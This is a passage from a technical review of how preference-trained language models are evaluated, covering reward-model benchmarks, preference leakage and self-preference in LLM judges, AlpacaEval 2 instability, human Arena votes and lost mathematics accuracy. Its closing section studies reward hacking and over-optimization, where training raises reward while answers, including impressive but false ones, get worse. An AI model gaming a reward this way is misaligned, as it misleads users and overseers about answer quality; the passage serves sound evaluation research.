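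Lai and colleagues report a starker case with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two labellers that were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each supervised the training of Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply with RRM-32B. Across their small set of labellers, plain accuracy correlated with the result of training at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a measure of accuracy that also required sound reasons correlated at above 0.92.

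Some reward models may also have adapted to the benchmarks. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) removed an irrelevant formatting instruction from 154 test items, along with the parts of the answers that complied with it. The accuracy of a leading Skywork reward model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four related models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points.

The DPO results of Chen and colleagues (2026) show the same pattern. ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score listed in their table, but the model trained with its labels had the lowest LC win rate of the trained models. RubricRM scored almost eight points lower on RewardBench and led to a win rate 3.2 points higher, assuming that the version in the benchmark comparison also labelled the training data. RM-Bench, which includes a penalty for style, ranks ArmoRM last of the four labellers, consistent with the win rates,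 but four labellers are too few to validate a benchmark. The same caution applies to *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six reward models against individual users' preferences. Rank correlations between three such benchmarks and later results ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.

### Which explanations can be separated?

The effect of finer scores is the easiest to isolate. Garg and colleagues used the same Mistral model to grade out of five and to answer "Yes", so outside preferences can't explain the 8.6-point difference between the two methods, though the change of prompt might. Researchers can also roughly separate the effect of length by comparing raw and LC win rates. Length explains much of the raw gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments and almost none of the gain from PairRM to ArmoRM.

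The effects of fewer errors, outside knowledge and a shared taste in format are still hard to separate, because training a reward model on new preferences can change all three at once. If GPT-4 supplied those preferences, closer agreement with a GPT-4 judge could equally reflect accuracy or taste. Lai and colleagues' results probably reflect accuracy and taste together, since outside preferences raised the judged scores but lowered the mathematics scores, while better reasons improved both scores. One way to separate them would be to train two otherwise identical reward models on the same answers, one with GPT-4's verdicts and one with human votes, and test the resulting chat models with judges from several families.

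## Do the rankings hold when the judge or the test setup changes?

If AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours models trained using it or related models, a training method can rank higher without producing better answers. Researchers can check for this by having a different judge score the same answers. Scores also depend on the prompts and sampling settings researchers use, because these change a model's answers.

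### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe the problem with three models. A data generator $M_G$ produces training data, a student $M_S$ learns from it, and a judge $M_J$ scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when the student's score is higher because the data generator and the judge are related:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{M_J}(y_S\mid x)\,\big|\,M_G\sim_{\text{rel}}M_J\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[S_{M_{J'}}(y_S\mid x)\,\big|\,M_G\nsim_{\text{rel}}M_{J'}\big]$$

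Here $y_S$ is the student's answer to prompt $x$, $S$ is the score a judge gives it, and $M_{J'}$ is a judge unrelated to the data generator but as good at assessing quality as the related judge. If the two judges weren't equally good, a higher score from the related judge could just mean that it assessed quality more accurately.

Two models count as related in three cases:

- They are the same model.
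- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to one family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used pretrained versions of both models so that earlier chat training couldn't bring in another teacher's style. They then compared the student models in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard questions, using each teacher as a judge.

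Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}+\frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right).$$

If GPT-4o gives its own student 59% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 41%, the score is 18%. For evenly matched students, the leakage score is thus roughly the gap in points between the two judges' win rates. A neutral judge halfway between them would differ from each by half as much. The scores, in percent, were:

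| Student | Teachers, also serving as judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4 | 18.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most pairs, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have largely similar preferences, in which case both would favour the same student and the score would stay near zero. If so, a judge from a different developer is not necessarily independent.

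The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which of them is wrong. A smaller test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer.

The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When shown two answers, GPT-4o identified its student's in 52.0% of cases, and Llama identified its student's in 29.8%. But a small trained classifier distinguished the answers of three students with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher models. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove the answers' style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini pair,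 neither change removed more than about a quarter of the leakage.

### Leakage through answers and through labels

The student models in the main experiment imitated a teacher's answers. External-reward methods usually take only rankings from an outside model, and Li and colleagues tested that case separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written data, then sampled two of its answers to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better answer, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these choices. The table compares the result with other links between the data generator and the judge, all for Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini models.

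| What the student received | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answers, for fine-tuning | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Answers from an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Answers from an earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 |
| Answers from a model in the judge's series | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Answers from a model in another series of the family | 3.3 | 2.2 |
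| The judge's preference labels, for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| The judge's answers as examples in the prompt, no training | −4.2 | −1.1 |

Preference labels leaked far less than answers, and on AlpacaEval 2 their effect may be zero. If two judges disagree on 30% of the 805 questions, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gap of 2.7 could be due to chance. The negative scores in the last row also suggest that values of this size can arise without leakage.

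A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences adds another step. GPT-4 labels the reward model's data, the reward model labels the student's answers, and a GPT-4 judge scores the student. Li and colleagues didn't test this chain. Their inheritance results show that a judge's preferences can persist through an extra generation when they are passed on in complete answers, but a label contains much less information than an answer, and the reward model's errors should weaken the effect further. On the other hand, many external-reward methods choose the best and worst of five answers, which pushes a model harder towards its labeller's preferences than choosing between two.

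If leakage through a reward model is no larger than leakage through direct labels, it would raise AlpacaEval 2 scores by one or two points, much less than the 7 to 8 points gained when ArmoRM replaced PairRM. However, this estimate is extrapolated from one student model and one pair of judges, and the Arena-Hard figure is almost three times as high.

Training on answers carries a greater risk. The fourth row of the table is close to a common setup where GPT-4o supplies the answers and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. Among the studies described so far, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* is the most exposed, because it used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge. Li and colleagues also mixed a teacher's answers with other data, in shares from 10% to 70%, and found that leakage grew with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold. The smallest students showed the most leakage, which matters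 because most comparisons of training methods use small models.

The public leaderboard provides little evidence on this question. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2 judge, ranked one place higher.

### Five models under three judges

AlpacaEval's authors had looked at a judge's preference for its own answers, or self-preference, in 2024. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with three judges and kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo therefore scores 50 with every judge. The other four models' win rates were:

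| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude rated GPT-4 Turbo's outputs above its own, and Mistral Large rated both other models' outputs above its own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

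The win rates themselves changed considerably with the judge. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% from Claude. Some of this was general leniency, since Mistral Large also scored the other three models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. Self-preference is easier to see in Claude's scores, which were 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's for Claude itself but 2.6 to 9.7 points lower for the three weaker models.

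This is an easy test of a ranking, because the models differ greatly in ability. For close comparisons, it matters how much the gaps between models change with the judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, by 15.1 with Claude and by 2.0 with Mistral. Among the models below the baseline, every gap between adjacent models changed by 5 to 9 points when one of the other judges replaced GPT-4 Turbo. The order stayed the same because the gaps that shrank were large to begin with.

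Training methods are often much closer together than that. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its method leads SPPO by less than a point. Two versions of one small model probably write more alike than Claude and Mistral do, so a new judge should change the gap between them less, but even a small change could reverse a lead of under a point.

### Seven algorithms under two judges

In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven algorithms on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, then scored the results with GPT-4 Turbo and with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. According to figures they cite, the two judges agree with people about equally often (68.5% and 67.5% of cases). RainbowPO is their own algorithm. The table gives LC win rates after one pass over the data, with ranks in brackets.

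| Algorithm | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 48.1 (1) | 61.4 (2) |
| SimPO | 48.0 (2) | 61.9 (1) |
| DPO | 38.0 (3) | 55.5 (4) |
| KTO | 35.6 (4) | 55.9 (3) |
| IPO | 34.8 (5) | 52.7 (6) |
| CPO | 31.9 (6) | 53.3 (5) |
| ORPO | 22.9 (7) | 48.4 (7) |

The methods ranked in broadly the same order with Llama as judge as with GPT-4 Turbo, with a rank correlation of 0.89. RainbowPO and SimPO stayed well ahead, and ORPO stayed last. But three of the six neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the methods in each of those three pairs were less than 3 points apart with GPT-4 Turbo. Rankings by raw win rate were less stable. CPO, which wrote the longest answers, came fourth with GPT-4 Turbo and first with Llama, though Llama's top four were within a point of each other.

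Small improvements were less consistent across judges than rankings were. Zhao and colleagues added six components to DPO one at a time. Four of them lowered the LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and raised it with Llama. For example, mixing a margin into the reference model lowered the win rate by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 2.9 with Llama, so a researcher using only one judge would have kept or dropped it depending on which judge that was.

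The Llama judge isn't neutral either, since it belongs to the same family as the seed model, and ArmoRM also derives from Llama 3. This shared origin may help explain why the Llama judge's scores are 13 to 26 points higher, although it could just give higher scores to any model compared against GPT-4 Turbo.

### The 2026 audits of judges

Judges have changed since 2024, and three audits from 2026 examine newer ones. None of the audits includes gpt-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval 2's default judge, so their findings are relevant to what happens when researchers replace it.

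Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench 350 items with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

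A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, the judge in several of the newer training papers, fell from eighth to eighteenth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench scores all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and adjacent judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. JudgeBench scores range much more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875. A judge that matches people's preferences about as well as other judges do can be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

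Repeating a test doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of at least 0.95, yet both clearly favoured answers in one position. Bias towards longer answers was tiny in all 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict. However, Norman and colleagues measured length bias with a single prompt, so dropping length control would be premature.

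Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and upgraded the judge, testing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 32B, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B reliably improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases made a reliable difference. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places.

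No judge was best on all four datasets. Asking the same judge several times helped little, because it tended to repeat its errors. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge's accuracy alone can't explain why a score changes when the judge is replaced. The new judge may be more capable, or it may have different biases or fail on different questions.

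Researchers usually choose judges by how often they agree with existing preference labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) question this measure in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They trained simple predictors that use only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. Compared with 50% by chance, these predictors matched the labels in 54.7% of pairs on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both versions of RewardBench, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The first RewardBench kept preferred answers short to prevent a bias towards length, but as a result the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

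A judge with 67% agreement on MT-Bench may therefore be relying only on surface features, and so may a reward model trained on such labels. This doesn't mean that two thirds of human preference is superficial, because good answers may tend to have a recognisable form and the predictors relied partly on quirks of each dataset. The predictors did much worse when Chen and colleagues applied them to a different dataset.

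The same study made minimal edits to scientific claims to test whether seven judges respond to changes in meaning. When an edit preserved the meaning, the judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases. When an edit made a claim overreach its evidence, they detected the change in only 31.9% of cases, and in 21.0% when the edit just removed a hedge. Most AlpacaEval instructions are simpler than this task, but the result fits the earlier observation that automatic judges weigh style more than accuracy.

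### One seed model, several scores

Scores can also differ when the judge stays the same. Papers have reported LC win rates of 22.9%, 24.6%, 25.0% and 26.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training, and *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports 24.0%.

Chance in the choice of questions doesn't easily explain a spread of 3.1 points. The standard error that papers often quote, about 1.4 points, is for raw win rates. For their trained models, Zhao and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 points for the raw win rate and 0.7 to 0.8 for the LC win rate. All of these papers also use the same 805 questions, so an unusually hard or easy set would affect them alike. The spread more likely comes from how each group obtained and scored the answers.

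One candidate is the chat template, the format that uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's in a chat model's training text. If a test script leaves out a marker, repeats one or adds a system message, the model receives input unlike its training text and may answer differently. These changes can affect a trained model differently from its seed model, especially if the later training used another template.

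Temperature also changes which answers a model gives. It divides the model's internal scores before they become probabilities, so a word that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is about 2.7 times as likely at 0.7. At any temperature above zero, answers also vary from run to run. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used a temperature of 0.7 and stopped answers at 1,024 tokens, a limit that can cut off answers from the models that write longest.

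The size of each effect on the seed scores is unknown, but prompts alone can change a score by more than 3 points. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored from 23% to 29% LC, depending on the length its prompt asked for. Even after length control, Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers and 30.3% when they asked for detail.

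Subtracting the seed model's score helps only if the test setup shifts the seed and trained models' scores equally. *AlphaDPO* reports 40.2% for DPO and Meng and colleagues report 40.3%, but their seed scores differ by 2 points. DPO's gain is therefore 16.2 points in *AlphaDPO* and 14.3 in Meng and colleagues' paper.

Training settings can matter far more than test settings. Zhao and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' recipe for the preference pairs, with five answers from the same seed and ArmoRM as labeller. Both groups used the same judge, yet their LC win rates differ widely:

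| Algorithm | Meng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 53.7 | 48.0 | −5.7 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 38.0 | −10.2 |
| IPO | 46.8 | 34.8 | −12.0 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 22.9 | −15.2 |
| KTO | 34.1 | 35.6 | +1.5 |
| CPO | 34.1 | 31.9 | −2.2 |

ORPO gained 12 points over the seed model in one paper and nothing in the other. For three of the six algorithms, the two groups' results differ by more than the average gain from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM. A 10-point gap is too small to reliably rank an external-reward method from one paper against a self-improving method from another, even when both papers report the same seed model and judge.

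### Tuning on the test

Researchers also use AlpacaEval 2 to choose their settings. Zhao and colleagues tuned one component at a time, choosing values by their benchmark score. AlpacaEval 2 has no separate questions for tuning, so the final score comes from the same 805 questions used to select the model.

Choosing the best result inflates the score a little even if no setting is better than the others. With five equally good settings and independent errors of 0.8 points, the best result would be about 0.9 points too high on average. With errors of 1.4 points, it would be 1.6 points too high. Inflation of this size could reverse a close comparison but could not explain a gain of 15 points.

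Training and tuning some methods less thoroughly than others is a bigger problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points after one epoch. When they trained both for three epochs and adjusted the settings further, DPO rose to 43.7% and SimPO rose less, to 48.4%, which cut the lead to 4.8 points. With the Llama judge, that lead was 0.8 points.

Checkpoint selection raises the same issue, since *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose the checkpoint behind its record 80.9%. The reward was 51 at that checkpoint and rose to 70 later in the run, so a developer who selected by reward alone would have kept a model with a lower AlpacaEval 2 score.

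### The default judge is gone

The paper with that record appeared in February 2026 and compares its result with the existing leaderboard. Such a comparison requires the leaderboard's judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, which was still available then. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that it would retire the model, and it ended access on 26 March 2026.

In April 2026, OpenAI listed the same model again, with a shutdown date of 23 October. A developer pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the model had already disappeared from the API. The developer's list gives the October date for fine-tuned versions, which may explain the second entry. Both dates have now passed, and OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but ordinary users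 can't run the original test.

The other versions of GPT-4 Turbo are no substitute for the old judge, because OpenAI also retired the January 2024 version in March and scheduled the April 2024 version for retirement in October. It recommended GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as replacements, but it plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 the following January, along with the remaining versions of GPT-4o.

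Any new AlpacaEval 2 score therefore normally comes from a different judge than the 2024 scores, so differences between them reflect changes in both the model and the judge. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama-3-70B as the judge, for example, raised the same DPO model's score from 38.0% to 55.5%. Length control doesn't remove the judge's effect, because the regression behind the LC win rate uses question difficulties that Dubois and colleagues estimated from the old judge's verdicts. Published 2024 scores can't serve as the comparison, but the old answers still exist, so a new judge can score them alongside new ones.

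## Do people and other tests agree with the higher scores?

A second language-model judge may agree with the first because both have the same biases. Votes from people who don't know which model wrote which answer are better evidence, as are tests that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Both kinds of evidence exist for models trained on external labels, and they only partly support the AlpacaEval 2 gains.

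### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. To check it against real outcomes, they trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different reward model's labels, and had the public compare them.

All nine runs used the same 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from a knowledge test and a mathematics dataset. The seed model answered each prompt 16 times at varying temperatures, and each reward model scored the 16 answers. The answer that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one. The researchers chose the rejected answer by drawing a rank at random, and used the same rank for all nine reward models. They then used DPO to train the seed model on each set of pairs.

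For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models with one another and with three untrained Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model, and learned the models' names only after voting. The Arena score comes from a Bradley–Terry fit on a scale where the difference between two scores gives the chance of a win:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_A-S_B)/400}}$$

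A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. The last column of the table converts the gap between each model and the seed into a share of votes in the same way. "Style-controlled" scores come from a fit that also accounts for response length and markdown formatting.

| Labeller | Arena score | 95% interval | Style-controlled | Expected wins against the seed (%) |
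|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 | 57.1 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 | 55.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 | 54.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 | 53.2 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 | 51.6 |
| (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the seed) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 | 50.0 |
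| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 | 49.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 49.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 | 49.1 |
| (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 | 46.3 |

Four labellers produced a model that people clearly preferred to the seed. ArmoRM's model probably improved too, but its interval overlaps the seed's. The other four labellers produced models that did about as well as the seed. Larger labellers did not reliably produce better models, since the 340B Nemotron came last and the 7B InternLM2 beat the 20B version by 31 points.

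This is the most direct test of whether a better reward model leads to answers that people prefer. The swap from PairRM to ArmoRM also changed little besides the labels, but GPT-4 Turbo scored the results. Here people scored them, so a language-model judge's tastes could not affect the outcome. People have tastes in style too, but controlling for length and markdown only reduces the best model's lead over the seed from 38 points to 32 and leaves the order of the top five labellers unchanged.

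The experiment's intervals account for chance in the voting but not for variation between training runs, and each labeller had only one run. Several of the researchers had helped to build the Athene reward models, which took the first two places. Blind voting rules out favouritism by voters, but the researchers' ties to Athene could still have influenced the choice of prompts or settings. None of the nine models was trained on its own labels, so the vote compares external reward models only with one another.

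### How large are the gains in people's eyes?

Frick and colleagues do not report AlpacaEval 2 scores for the nine models, but a rough comparison is possible for ArmoRM. Meng and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate from 26.0% to 48.2% by training it with DPO on ArmoRM's labels. That change of 0.97 in log-odds equals about 170 points on the Arena scale, compared with the 11 points that training on ArmoRM's labels added in the public vote.

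People disagree with one another more than a single judge disagrees with itself, so differences between models are smaller in a vote. To allow for this, each gain can be compared with the gap between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2, equivalent to a lead of about 70 Arena points over the 8B version. In the vote, the gap between the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models was 50 points. The gain from DPO on ArmoRM's labels was more than twice the 8B-to-70B gap on AlpacaEval 2, but about a fifth of it in the vote. Even with the best of the nine labellers, the gain was only three quarters of that gap.

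Differences between the two experiments could explain some of this contrast. Frick and colleagues used about an eighth as many prompts, drew rejected answers at random instead of taking the worst, and started from a newer seed. The exact ratio therefore means little, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates how much preference training improves answers for users.

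### Predicting the votes from benchmarks

PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers, each with a human vote. How often a reward model agreed with the voters was the best predictor of the final Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scoring each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, instead of its average, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suspect this is because training exploits any weak spot in the reward model. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found it by comparing dozens of combinations of measures and categories.

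RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a correlation can easily vanish or reverse within such a narrow range, so this result doesn't make RewardBench useless. Scores on RewardBench and PPE's human-preference test correlated at 0.94 across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, some of which were deliberately poor.

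Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 chat models and compared the ranking with the one from human votes. How closely the two rankings matched had almost no relation to the results of training. In the most extreme case, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking on hard prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the human ranking, but the model picked the preferred answer in only 56.6% of pairs, and training on its labels produced no improvement that voters noticed. A reward model can rank chat models well despite many mistakes on single answers, because the mistakes can cancel out over thousands of answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using rank correlation to choose a judge and accuracy on pairs to choose a labeller.

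AlpacaEval 2's validation is a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena. That correlation is weaker evidence once training has pushed a model towards a particular style of answer, because the judge's errors on that style no longer cancel out.

### SimPO's result on Chatbot Arena

The public has also evaluated one model with a very high AlpacaEval 2 score. Meng and colleagues made it by training Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels. This raised the LC win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while DPO reached 67.8% on the same kind of data. The SimPO model's Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%.

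The researchers used only automatic tests during development, then submitted their best model to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model, and on 16 September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Since no human votes had guided the training or selection, these rankings are good evidence that some of the improvement was real.

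The Arena vote is less clear evidence of the size of the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2 the model scored 17 points higher than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which would be extraordinary for a 9B model of that year, but in the Arena it ranked 25th. Meng and colleagues give only the ranks, without scores or intervals, and they entered no version trained with labels other than ArmoRM's. The result therefore supports the recipe as a whole but can't show how much ArmoRM contributed.

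### The loss in mathematics

SimPO training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 68.7% to 50.7% with PairRM's labels and to 55.7% with ArmoRM's. AlpacaEval 2 scores did not reflect this drop. DPO lowered accuracy to 49.8% and 54.5%, respectively. Three of the training losses with an imitation term (SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) kept accuracy within about four points of the starting model's with either labeller, but their win rates were much lower. Adding an imitation term to SimPO raised its GSM8K accuracy to 64.1% but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points.

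ArmoRM's labels led to higher win rates than PairRM's and, with seven of the nine algorithms, to better mathematics scores. ArmoRM may match the judge's preferences more closely, but that alone would not obviously improve mathematics scores. SimPO with ArmoRM's labels also raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 51.7% to 63.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed, so the model had not become worse in general.

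Much of the damage depended on the learning rate. Meng and colleagues tested this with a different protocol, in which the model sees no worked examples, so the seed's GSM8K score is higher here:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
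| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Two thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 came with a loss of only 1.5 points in mathematics. The last nine points came with a loss of almost 20 more points in mathematics and over seven in general knowledge. Meng and colleagues released the model in the bottom row, which scores highest on AlpacaEval 2.

A high win rate doesn't always come with such a loss. Gemma's mathematics score was 87.4% before SimPO training and 88.0% afterwards, and the learning rate had little effect. Meng and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two models. The other model's lower GSM8K score shows that the LC win rate can rise by 28 points while a model loses an ability that some users need, but it doesn't show that the model's ordinary chat answers became worse.

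MT-Bench scores hardly changed. With GPT-4 Turbo grading, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 6.9 out of 10 before training and 7.0 after SimPO with either set of labels. This is weak evidence against a real gain, because scores for all nine algorithms were between 6.7 and 7.2 with both sets of labels. Meng and colleagues conclude that the test separates methods poorly, probably because of its small size and single-answer grading.

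### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the scores a better reward model gives. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when selecting the best of many answers.

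The formula behind DPO shows how training can make a rare kind of answer dominant if the reward model overrates it. Ideal training on a reward $r$ makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Suppose the seed model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good ones 10% of the time, and impressive but false ones 0.1% of the time. Their true quality is 0, 2 and −2, but the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4, so it is wrong only about the rarest kind.

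| Optimization | Share of false answers | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $\beta=1$ | 3% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| $\beta=1/2$ | 32% | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| $\beta=1/3$ | 80% | 3.59 | −1.20 |

Reward and quality both rise at first as good answers replace ordinary ones, but only the reward keeps rising once false answers start to replace the good ones. This reward model would look almost perfect on the seed model's own answers, since it scores only one in a thousand of them wrongly.

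*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more generally, that errors among the highest-scored answers do the most harm. In its analysis, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can still bring the win rate close to the optimum. Other errors may not lower quality at all. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model's ranking stays correct if it adds the same constant to every score.

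A reward model's advantage can also disappear when another model is trained on its scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes labellers that reason before they score. They beat labellers that score without reasoning on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed during training.

In recent runs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, reported in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, DPPO's LC win rate rose from 59.4% to 80.9% by step 150, then fell while the reward from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B kept climbing. At step 150, before the decline, DPPO's reward was much higher than GRPO's (51.3 versus 36.7), but its win rate was only 3.9 points higher.

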